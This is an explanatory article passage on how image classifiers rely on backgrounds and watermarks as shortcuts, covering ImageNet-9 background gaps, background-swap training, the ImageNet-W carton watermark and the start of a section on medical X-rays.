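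In a passage on recognising objects from the background, *Shape-guided Object Inpainting* (2022) cites the work on ImageNet-9 as evidence that networks can reach over 70% when the object is masked. The only background-only score that high is 70.9%, from the network trained and tested on black outlines, where every object's silhouette was still visible. With tiled boxes, the corresponding score was 50.3%.

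Even the tiled score includes some leakage. But leakage is unlikely to account for most of the score in networks trained on complete photographs, because they scored 41.5% to 45.7%, about twice as high as the network trained on objects against black.

### Tiles or learned inpainting?

To make the tiled version, Xiao and colleagues take the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the picture entirely outside the box. They repeat this strip until it covers an area the size of the picture, then use the result to fill the box. The filling often looks artificial, with repeated patterns and visible seams, but every pixel in it comes from the background of the same photograph.

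A neural network trained to fill gaps would usually produce a more natural picture. Xiao and colleagues avoided such networks because they also learn from photographs, and may have learned the associations that the test is meant to measure. In their example, an inpainting network may have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect. If a classifier then answered "insect", it would be recognising the insect that the network had added, but the experimenter would think it had inferred the answer from the flower. The worry is realistic, since *Shape-guided Object Inpainting* presents a method that generates a whole object to suit the surrounding background. Learned inpainting was also slow, and often inaccurate for gaps as large as those in many ImageNet pictures.

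In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used learned inpainting, supervised by people, to remove the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures along detailed outlines. They then tested networks that had to choose among all 1,000 classes. Six representative networks named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. Across a larger group of 35 networks, the correct label was among the top five guesses for up to about 40% of the pictures.

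These scores are much higher than the ordinary AlexNet's 3.83% and 9.11%, but the reason isn't clear. The networks are newer, the outlines leave more background than boxes do, and smooth filling is less disruptive than a black rectangle. The inpainting network may also have left traces of the object that the supervisors didn't notice.

Even the wrong answers are related to the right one more often than chance would predict. Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by how similarly ten trained classifiers treat them, so that a hen, for example, is close to other birds. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the answers. A background often narrows the choice to a family of related classes. This helps explain why background-only scores are so much higher with nine broad classes than with 1,000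 narrow ones, although guessing is also easier with nine.

### From available information to actual use

A high score for a network trained on backgrounds shows that the backgrounds in those photographs help predict the object's label, but it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers use them. Even a network trained on complete photographs that scores well on backgrounds alone may use the background only when the object is missing, like the invented animal classifier in the first section.

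Zhu and colleagues fed the objects to one AlexNet and the backgrounds to another, then took a weighted sum of the two sets of scores. Accuracy rose from 60.82% with the object alone to 61.75% with both, which suggests that much of the information in the background is redundant once the object is visible. However, a fixed sum is a crude way to combine the scores, because the background may matter a great deal in the few pictures where the object is hard to recognise. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, cite a later experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier trained on backgrounds was right about nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained on objects got wrong. They argue against dismissing all such context as spurious.

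Background-only scores are also a poor guide to which network a misleading background will affect most. Of the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L, AlexNet had the lowest score on the tiled pictures, 41.5%, and VGG16 had the highest, 45.7%. But when the object was visible, replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 22 points and VGG16's by only 13.

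## What happens when the object is moved to another background?

The drops of 22 points for AlexNet and 13 for VGG16 are examples of the background gap, or BG-gap. Xiao and colleagues use it to measure how much a network depends on the background when the object is in view. It compares two kinds of ImageNet-9 composite. Tiles cover whatever object the new background originally showed. The correct label is always that of the pasted object, so a dog on a coral reef still counts as a dog. Then

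BG-gap = (accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class) − (accuracy with backgrounds from a random class).

Both accuracies are measured on composite images, so both include errors caused by ragged outlines and unfamiliar scenery. The difference between them is mainly the effect of the background's class. A later section explains how to separate this effect from that of editing.

| Network | Trained on | Own-class background | Random background | BG-gap |
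|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16 | IN-9L | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

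Among the ten networks that Xiao and colleagues compared, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on IN-9L.

These figures slightly understate the effect of a wrong background. If the random backgrounds carry no information about the label, about one in nine must come from the object's own class by chance. In the Mixed-Next composites, the background always comes from the next class, so it never matches the object's class. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 71.2% on these composites, 18.7 points below its score with own-class backgrounds.

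### Does a smaller gap mean a more robust network?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet depend less on backgrounds. The two ResNet-50s in the table fit this conclusion, with a gap of 6.0 points for the ImageNet network and 14.3 for the IN-9L network. However, they are almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. Nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from composites with a suitable background, where the IN-9L network scores 7.6 points higher. The ImageNet version of the Wide ResNet even does 5 points worse on random backgrounds than the IN-9L version, despite its smaller gap. A network can therefore have a small gap because it gains little from a helpful background, even if it copes poorly with a misleading one.

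Neither finer labels nor more training pictures explained why the ImageNet networks had a smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small pixel changes designed to mislead it, but this did not reduce the gap to that of the ImageNet networks either.

More accurate ImageNet-trained networks were better at labelling backgrounds without objects, yet tended to have smaller gaps. MobileNetV3, with an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9%, scored 15.7% on the tiled backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate network, at 80.0%, scored 20.6% on the backgrounds and had a gap of 7.8 points. These trends are compatible because a network can learn more about meadows while also getting better at recognising cows, so its answer depends on the meadow in fewer cases. The relationship between accuracy and gap size is loose, though, as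 the ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but was not the most accurate.

### How many pictures need their background?

The gap is an average, so it does not identify the pictures for which the background matters. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested each picture in three versions: the original photograph, the object on a random background, and the tiled background without the object. They counted a picture as requiring its background if a network labelled the first version correctly but the second incorrectly. The third version showed whether the background was enough by itself or the network needed both background and object. Together, these two groups made up about 35% of the pictures for a network trained on the basic ImageNet-9 set.

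When an object is moved to a new background, that background can also affect the prediction. Suppose a network correctly labels a dog on a lawn but labels the image "fish" when the dog is on a reef. The network may be able to recognise the dog without the lawn, and the reef may have influenced the prediction more than the dog did. Because the analysis treats the composite as a test of the object alone, it would still count the original prediction as dependent on the lawn.

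Testing objects on a black background gives some idea of how much this matters, because black contains no competing scenery. The network behind the 35% figure labelled 86.0% of the originals correctly, 63.2% of the objects on black and 53.6% of those on random backgrounds. Its accuracy fell by 23 points on black and 32 points on random backgrounds. Even the 23-point drop may overstate how often the network needed the original scene, because black backgrounds are unfamiliar too.

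The 35% also depends on the network. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger IN-9L set correctly labelled 96.3% of the originals and 75.6% of the random composites. If both versions contain the same objects, the network must have gone from right to wrong on at least 20.7% of the pictures (96.3 − 75.6) and at most 24.4%, the share of composites it got wrong. By the same criterion, this network requires the original background for between 21% and 24% of the pictures. With black backgrounds instead of random ones, the range is 12% to 16%.

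More recent work compares pairs of composites picture by picture. *Inference Dynamics* pairs an own-class composite with a random one only if both show the same object in the same place. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used such pairs to audit 72 networks. It counts a network as relying on a picture's background if the network is right on the own-class background, but the random background changes its answer or lowers the probability of the right class by at least 0.20. It separately records whether the answer changes to the class of the new background, a more specific sign that the background has outweighed the object.

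A classifier that passes this test on a picture can still be sensitive to other changes to it. For some pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.02 between the two backgrounds, a different alteration of the background changed the classifier's answer or shifted the probability of the right class by 0.20 or more.

### What does the worst background show?

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would cause a network to misclassify a particular object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class.

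This result concerns the worst case among many attempts, so it is easy to misread as an error rate. If each background has a probability *p* of misleading the network about an object, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* backgrounds succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The eight other classes have 3,600 test pictures in total. If an experimenter tried the background from each picture on every object, and each background had an independent chance of about one in 1,700 of misleading the network, at least one background would mislead it for 87.5% of the objects. Real backgrounds are not independent attempts, and their success rate is certainly higher, but the example shows why a worst-case figure can be very high even when most backgrounds do no harm.

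Some backgrounds mislead classifiers much more often than others. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L misclassify 52% of objects from other classes as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so much less often. For 66.6% of these objects, at least one insect background caused the error.

The worst case does matter if someone can choose the background to deceive the classifier. The uneven success rates also matter for fixed cameras, because a camera that happens to face a particularly misleading scene will have the same problem with every object that passes.

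### Recent networks on composites

Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, ran the ImageNet-9 test on three image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use. The three had the same design and learned from the same pool of about 92 million captioned pictures, but with different training goals. Two of the goals, InfoNCE and SigLIP, reward an encoder for matching each picture to its own caption and not to the captions of other pictures. The third, LeVLJEPA, trains an encoder to predict a numerical summary of the caption from the picture, and of the picture from the caption, without using mismatched pairs.

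The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output for the unedited ImageNet-9 pictures, then tested the classifier on the composites. The paper discusses only the drops in score from the originals to the composites, but readers can also calculate the background gap from its scores.

| Encoder | Original | Own-class background | Random background | Drop from original to random | BG-gap |
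|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.21 | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to the background because its accuracy falls least from the originals to either kind of composite, but that drop also includes the effect of cutting and pasting. Measured by the gap, SigLIP depends slightly less on the background's class than LeVLJEPA does. The difference of 0.2 points corresponds to about eight of the 4,050 test pictures, which is too few to justify ranking one model above the other. LeVLJEPA is the most accurate of the three models on every version of the pictures.

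The gaps are within the range that Xiao and colleagues found for ImageNet networks in 2020. The scores of 77% to 80% on random backgrounds are also close to the 78.0% scored by the best networks they trained on IN-9L. The encoders tested here are mid-sized research models, and larger systems may do better, but training on tens of millions of captioned pictures has not been enough to remove the gap.

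Bersch and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They pasted objects onto their inpainted backgrounds and used their classifier-based ranking to order the pairs by how similar the object's class was to the background's original class. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy fell as similarity decreased, with a total drop of about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairs. The drop persisted after they accounted for the object's size and position and for the particular objects and backgrounds.

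Even the most similar pairs combine an object with backgrounds from the 25 closest other classes, not from its own, so these figures are not background gaps. The result also depends on the definition of similarity, as the curves looked quite different when Bersch and colleagues measured it by the classes' positions in WordNet or by the similarity of their names in a language-trained model. The steady decline was therefore found for similarity as measured by a classifier, and it need not hold for classes that people would consider related.

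For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the objects became less related to the scene. This happened more often in human surroundings, while most of the harmful effects on accuracy occurred in natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes of the same kind look more alike and so become more strongly associated with particular objects, but they did not test this explanation.

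### Training on swapped backgrounds

When a network is trained on composites with random backgrounds, the background no longer helps it predict the label. Xiao and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on these composites with one trained on the original images. They also trained one on own-class composites, whose backgrounds still match the label.

| Tested on | Trained on originals | Trained on own-class composites | Trained on random composites |
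|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Own-class backgrounds | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Random backgrounds | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Backgrounds of the next class | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Objects on black | 63.2% | 61.7% | 74.9% |

Training on random composites almost eliminated the gap. Xiao and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 17.3 points on random backgrounds (their table implies 18.0) and by 22.3 points on backgrounds that never match. The network's accuracy varied by less than 4 points across all five versions. But this training also lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points.

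Most of this loss seems to come from training on composites at all, rather than from ignoring useful backgrounds. The network trained on own-class composites still lost 10.9 points on the originals, even though its training pictures kept the link between background and label. The training composites had not been cleaned, and they included bad outlines and visible tiles. Making the backgrounds random accounts for only about 2 points more.

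Later results support this reading. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, made better composites from the whole of ImageNet and could mix them with the original photographs during training. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A segmentation program outlines the labelled object, and an inpainting program fills the hole it leaves. Six trained classifiers help choose among several possible outlines. They favour one for which the cut-out object is easy to recognise and the filled background no longer suggests its class.
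2. During training, the program pastes the object onto a background at a random position, varies its size and softens its edges. The background can be the object's own, one from the same class or one from any class.

The method usually raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The largest gain was 6 points, from 69.5% to 75.5%, for a vision transformer trained with only basic image variations such as cropping and flipping. With stronger standard variations, the same design scored 81.9% both with and without the method. A ResNet-50 improved from 78.3% to 78.8%. Nauen and colleagues also report that their networks relied less on backgrounds. The method changes the object's size and position as well, so the new backgrounds alone may not explain the higher accuracy. But the results show that breaking the link between object and background need not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

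ForAug relies on large general-purpose programs to find the objects. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) instead train a small detector. This may suit industrial or scientific pictures that general programs handle badly. For *Waterbirds*, they marked the bird on a coarse 16-by-16 grid in 287 pictures. Trained on these pictures, the detector found the birds in the rest of the training set. An inpainting network then filled in the backgrounds, and they trained the classifier on new random combinations of birds and backgrounds.

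In a particularly difficult test, every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird was on land. With ordinary training, accuracy was 33.4% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Training with swapped backgrounds raised this to about 92%, and raised overall accuracy from 68.4% to 95.1%. Many other methods for reducing shortcuts did no better than ordinary training here, because they need at least a few training pictures in which the bird and the background don't match.

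Painting the hole in the average colour of the picture worked almost as well as inpainting. Leaving parts of the bird in the background did much more harm than this simpler filling, presumably because scraps of one bird then appeared behind another. Cutting out too much background around the bird had little effect.

The *Waterbirds* result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the test pictures are also composites, and a classifier trained on pasted birds has an advantage in recognising them. Roder and Schweighofer also used two collections of computer-generated pictures. On the first, which shows four kinds of vehicle, accuracy in the worst combination rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. The second shows dogs. On its easiest test, ordinary training already reached 89.1%, and swapping backgrounds made no real difference (88.9%). The benefit depends on how closely the background and the label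 are linked in training, and on how completely that link breaks afterwards.

### When is it wrong to use the background?

One objection to this line of research is that a background is legitimate evidence. People use context too, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. In the analysis that produced the 35% figure, their network misclassified only about 3% of the unedited pictures because of a confusing background.

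Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining pieces of evidence, shows how much weight a background deserves. Let *o* be the appearance of the object, *b* the background and *y* the class. If the object's appearance and the background are independent within each class, then

P(*y* | *o*, *b*) ∝ P(*y*) × P(*o* | *y*) × P(*b* | *y*).

Consider an animal in fog that is either a cow or a camel, with both equally common. Suppose that its blurred shape is twice as likely for a cow, while sand is nine times as likely behind a camel. The odds are then 9 to 2 in favour of a camel, and "camel" is the better answer even though the shape suggests a cow. When the fog lifts, the shape might be 1,000 times as likely for a cow. The odds are now 1,000 to 9 in favour of a cow, and the sand should no longer decide the answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

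The calculation may also explain why more accurate networks have learned more about backgrounds but are misled by them less. When a network is poor at recognising shapes, it gets only weak evidence from the object, and the background often determines its answer. The same background changes fewer of a better network's answers because that network gets stronger evidence from the object.

Using the background becomes an error when a network gives it more weight than is justified where the network is used. This can happen because the link between background and label differs from the one in the training data. On a coast where cows often graze on the beach, sand is no longer nine times as likely behind a camel as behind a cow, but a network trained elsewhere will still treat it as if it were. In random composites, each background is equally likely for every class, so any weight a network gives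 it can only do harm.

A network can also give the background too much weight when the link between background and label hasn't changed, if the scene overrides a clearly visible object. Xiao and colleagues think this happens with ImageNet networks. They argue that people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures, so the networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. This is plausible, but they inferred it rather than measuring how people respond to the same composites. Cutting out an object can also damage its outline, which leaves less evidence of what the object is and would make relying on the background more reasonable.

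Even when it is sensible for a classifier to use context, doing so concentrates its errors on objects in unusual places. Of the 4,795 training pictures in *Waterbirds*, only 56 show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier trained on the full set was right 93.6% of the time overall but only 74.9% of the time in its worst combination of bird and background. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. For sorting holiday photographs, the higher average accuracy from using context may justify occasional mistakes, but a system that has to detect cows on a motorway must recognise them in a place where they rarely appear.

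## Do watermarks mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet?

An experimenter can cut an object out of its background, but a watermark may run across the object and remain as a cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class, which consists of cardboard boxes, have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. The characters give the names of carton factories or of people to contact there, so the link between text and boxes probably comes from the web pages that supplied the pictures. None of the 50 validation pictures of cartons, which researchers use for testing, has such a watermark.

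The source tags on the horse photographs appeared in both the training set and the test set, so they raised the test score, whereas the carton watermark could not. A ResNet-50 labelled only 48% of the test cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all test pictures. This difference does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because cartons may be hard to recognise for other reasons. Heatmaps cannot show whether the model relies on the text or the box, because they highlight the middle of the picture, where both are. Li and colleagues suggest that this overlap is one reason earlier researchers missed the problem.

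### The same text on every test picture

ImageNet-W tests for the shortcut by adding the same text to all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The text is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in half-transparent white. In a standard picture, 224 pixels wide, the six characters are each about 36 pixels wide and together span nearly the full width. The object remains visible behind them.

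ImageNet-W has two main measures. The overall drop is the accuracy a model loses across all 1,000 classes when the text is present, and the carton rise is the accuracy it gains on the 50 carton pictures. The researchers also recorded how much the text raised the average probability that a model assigns to "carton" across all the pictures. The table shows some of their results as of 2023, with the changes in percentage points.

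| Model | Trained on | Unedited accuracy | Overall drop | Change in "carton" probability | Carton rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 8.7 | +1.20 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | 6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | 3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web pictures | 76.5% | 4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
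| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 4.9 | +0.03 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | 3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

The models labelled ViT are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. CLIP models learn to match web pictures with their captions. They can then label a picture by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet.

Adding a watermark to the images cut the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The model correctly labelled pictures of hens, ostriches and tiger sharks without the watermark, but labelled them as cartons once it was added. Across the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on the carton class rose by an average of 26.7 points.

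### Why is a rise on cartons better evidence than a fall elsewhere?

Large text hides part of the object and adds unrelated edges, so it would probably lower accuracy, including on cartons, even if a network had never learned to associate Chinese characters with boxes. Instead, the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% (24 of 50 pictures) to 88% (44 of 50). A learned link between the text and the label can explain this rise, but hiding part of the box cannot.

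The table also shows that much of the overall drop in accuracy has causes other than this shortcut. When the ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the top class can have a low probability, but they suggest that many of the new wrong predictions were classes other than "carton". For the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy fell by 4.9 points while the probability of "carton" rose by 0.03, so nearly all of its errors must have another cause.

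A model can therefore look much more robust on one measure than on the other. MAE ViT-H/14 lost only 3.5 points of accuracy overall, about an eighth of the ResNet-50's loss, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 30 points, compared with 40 for the ResNet-50. It was much better at recognising objects behind the text, but the text still helped it identify cartons.

The carton rise also has weaknesses. A network that labelled every covered picture "carton" would get all the cartons right, whatever the covering was, and some networks do predict "carton" more often when an experimenter masks part of a picture (a later section returns to this). A model that already recognises most unmarked cartons also has little room to improve. With 50 pictures, each one counts for two points, so the rises of 12 to 16 points in the CLIP models amount to six to eight pictures.

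Li and colleagues tested 32 models, and adding the text raised accuracy on cartons in every one, by between 6 and 52 points. They then repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a separate test set with only ten cartons. The ResNet-50 classified seven more of them correctly with the text. The two CLIP ViT-L/14 models showed no change in accuracy, although their average probability for "carton" rose by about 4 and 9 points. The evidence is therefore very strong for networks trained on ImageNet and weaker for CLIP. The researchers also found watermarked cartons in the LAION collections, so it is plausible that CLIP models learned a milder form of the same shortcut.

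### What happens with other texts?

If covering the picture with any writing caused the increase for carton, other scripts should cause it too. The researchers tried seven texts on the ResNet-50.

| Text | Script | Overall drop | Carton rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shortcut", three times | Chinese | 26.6 | +40 |
| "one two three four five six" | Chinese | 6.1 | +22 |
| "shortcut", twice | Korean | 12.3 | +34 |
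| "shortcut" | Japanese | 2.7 | +18 |
| "shortcut" | English | 6.4 | +8 |
| First 12 letters of the alphabet | Latin | 5.5 | +4 |
| "shortcut" | Arabic | 7.8 | +4 |

The Arabic text did almost three times as much damage overall as the Japanese text, but it added only two correct carton predictions, while the Japanese text added nine. Damaging the picture and making the classifier more likely to predict "carton" are evidently separate effects. The second is strongest for East Asian scripts, whose characters look most like those on the training pictures. The few extra carton predictions with English, Latin letters and Arabic may be due to chance or to a weak link between boxes and writing in general.

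These texts are imperfect controls because they differ in length and in how much of the picture they cover. These differences must account for part of the variation in the overall drop.

Li and colleagues conclude that a watermark's presence matters, not its content. Their results support this only if "content" refers to the meaning of the words, because the shape of the characters matters a great deal. When the watermark was a different line of six Chinese characters, all numerals, the network's accuracy fell by 6.1 points instead of 26.6, which the researchers attribute to the numerals' simpler shapes. They say they chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, so the fall from 76.1% to 49.4% is the worst result among seven texts, and a typical Chinese watermark would probably lower accuracy less.

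### Which other classes react to Chinese text?

Some of the wrong predictions other than "carton" may also come from the watermark, if networks trained on ImageNet have learned to link Chinese text with other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for such classes in 20 of these networks. They made four marked copies of each of 998 pictures, with a random string of seven symbols at a random position. The symbols were Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits.

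They then examined the score for each of the 1,000 classes separately. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture scores higher for the class than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means the text makes no consistent difference, 1 means every marked picture scores higher than every unmarked one, and 0 means the reverse.

Chinese text had a much stronger effect than the other three kinds. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", in addition to "carton". Scores for some other classes consistently fell when Chinese text was present. In GoogLeNet, one of the older networks, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to it. For the other kinds of text, the classes with the highest values included "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is part of the object. Bykov and colleagues argue that a reaction to text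 is reasonable for a book jacket but a Clever Hans effect for a broom. "Monitor" is less clear, since monitors often display text.

The other scripts control for the effect of covering part of the picture, as in the ImageNet-W comparison, and the random positions show that the text need not be in the middle to affect the scores. But if Chinese text raised the score for "broom" by a small, steady amount, the AUC could be high even though "broom" never came first. The count of 285 therefore doesn't mean that a watermark can make GoogLeNet choose any of 285 wrong labels.

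The reaction also matters for tasks unrelated to ImageNet. Developers often keep a trained network's earlier layers fixed and train only a new last layer on their own pictures. Some of the numbers that the fixed layers produce, called features, may respond to Chinese text. Bykov and colleagues tested this with DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection with 256 classes. They ranked the network's features by their sensitivity to Chinese text, left out the most sensitive ones and trained a new last layer on the rest.

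Leaving out 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to the watermark. Leaving out up to 10% reduced it further and had no significant effect on accuracy. Apparently, a small set of features caused much of this sensitivity, and accuracy on the new task hardly depended on them. But the researchers tested only one network on one new task, and they again measured scores rather than whether the predicted labels changed.

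Their search also works only for cues that someone already suspects. *SLANT* (2024) describes a partly automatic search for logos, such as company brands and graphic signs, that mislead models in the same way without containing any particular script.

### Are newer models still affected?

No scores on the original ImageNet-W seem to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 figures remain the best guide to the carton shortcut. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W to compare methods that remove a concept from an image encoder's output. A good method should restore accuracy to its level on the same pictures without the concept, and do no harm on pictures that never contained it.

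The benchmark therefore evaluates the removal methods, not how strongly current models rely on the watermark. Its three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) also date from 2023 or earlier.

Two papers give indirect evidence that text in a picture still affects models. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resisted spurious cues better than simple classifiers trained on CLIP's output, but did significantly worse when pictures contained misleading text. Larger versions did better. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows unedited ImageNet pictures in which the patches that most influence the prediction lie on a watermark instead of the object. These are examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

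### Can removing one shortcut strengthen another?

The obvious remedy is to train on edited pictures, as researchers did with swapped backgrounds. Li and colleagues tried this for several cues and found that classifiers that improved on one cue often got worse on another, a pattern they compare to the game Whac-A-Mole.

For the main comparison on ImageNet, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using a mixture of original and edited pictures. One kind of edit gave objects random backgrounds, and another added random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. A third, style transfer, repainted pictures in the style of other images to make texture less useful.

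| Pictures used for the last layer | Overall watermark drop | Carton rise | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 25.4 | +30 | 5.19 |
| With random backgrounds | 25.0 | +36 | 4.67 |
| With style transfer | 25.9 | +36 | 5.66 |
| With random watermarks | 5.8 | +14 | 5.34 |

Random backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.19 to 4.67 points but increased the carton rise from 30 to 36. The researchers attribute this increase to the watermark's position on the carton. Because the watermark survives when the background changes, it remains a reliable cue while the background becomes unreliable. Style transfer also preserves the text and sometimes makes it stand out more.

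The explanation is sensible, but the differences behind it are small. The six-point difference on cartons amounts to three pictures. The overall watermark drop became slightly smaller with random backgrounds, which would suggest a little less reliance on the watermark. After training with random watermarks, the background gap rose from 5.19 to 5.34, a difference of about six of the 4,050 test pictures. The ImageNet results alone would not justify calling this a general dilemma.

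*UrbanCars*, a collection the same researchers assembled from cut-out photographs, provides better evidence. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each of these matches the car's label in 95% of the training pictures. The researchers used GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups of pictures with high error, and defined the groups by background. On pictures where only the second object was misleading, accuracy was 86.5% with ordinary training but 69.1% with GroupDRO. When they defined the groups by the second object instead, accuracy on pictures with a misleading background fell from 82.2% to 64.3%. These are averages of six training runs, and the differences are far too large to depend on a few pictures.

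### Does the network rely more on the other cue?

A network can get worse in this way even if the weight it gives to the remaining cue doesn't change. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple model in which the object and each cue add or subtract a fixed amount of evidence. The answer is right if the total is positive:

total = object + cues that match the label − cues that don't.

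Suppose the object contributes 3, the background 2 and the watermark 4 (invented numbers). If the background is helpful and the watermark is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the network is right. Training on random backgrounds reduces the background's contribution to zero, so the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the network is wrong. An experimenter would find more errors on images with misleading watermarks because the background no longer helps to offset the watermark, even though the watermark still contributes 4.

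When both cues are misleading, the total rises from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1, so the network is still wrong, but by less. In this model, removing a cue can therefore lower accuracy for some groups of pictures, but never for the worst group. The *UrbanCars* results fit this prediction. Grouping by background lowered accuracy when only the second object was misleading, but raised it from 29.3% to 39.5% when both cues were.

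Alavi tested the idea on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, with a semi-transparent "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second cue. After training with random backgrounds, accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. After training with random watermarks, accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. Alavi used AI tools in the theory, experiments and text of this single-author preprint, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

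The same mechanism may have contributed to the carton result. If the ResNet-50 recognised fewer unmarked cartons without their backgrounds, adding the watermark could correct more pictures, and the rise for cartons would grow even if the model did not associate the text with cartons any more strongly.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to deal with all the known cues at once. Li and colleagues trained four separate last layers on the same fixed features, one for original pictures and one for each of the three kinds of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind each picture is, and the four layers' outputs are weighted by that estimate. This reduced the carton rise to 10 points, the overall watermark drop to 6.2 and the background gap to 3.82, with almost no loss of accuracy on unedited pictures. But the method requires a list of the cues in advance, and the watermarks used in training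 closely resemble those in the test.

Drawing up such a list is harder when a network has several cues for the same label. In another of Alavi's experiments, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted cues. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed the label, because the other seven still supported the original one. A test that counted changed labels found none of the cues in three of five training runs, whereas a test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

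## What have the same tests found in medical images?

Medical image classifiers should respond to signs of disease, just as other image classifiers should respond to the object. These signs include changes in the lungs on a chest X-ray and, for skin cancer, a mole or other abnormal patch of skin, called a lesion. Spurious cues come from the equipment and the people who took the picture, and include printed letters, ink and the patient's posture. Because these cues often vary between hospitals, researchers can compare the result of an edit with the classifier's performance at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

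Most of these experiments report an AUC. This is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

### X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported classifiers that recognised the disease in chest X-rays. In most of their papers, all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one public repository and the others came from elsewhere. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising where an X-ray came from instead of the disease.

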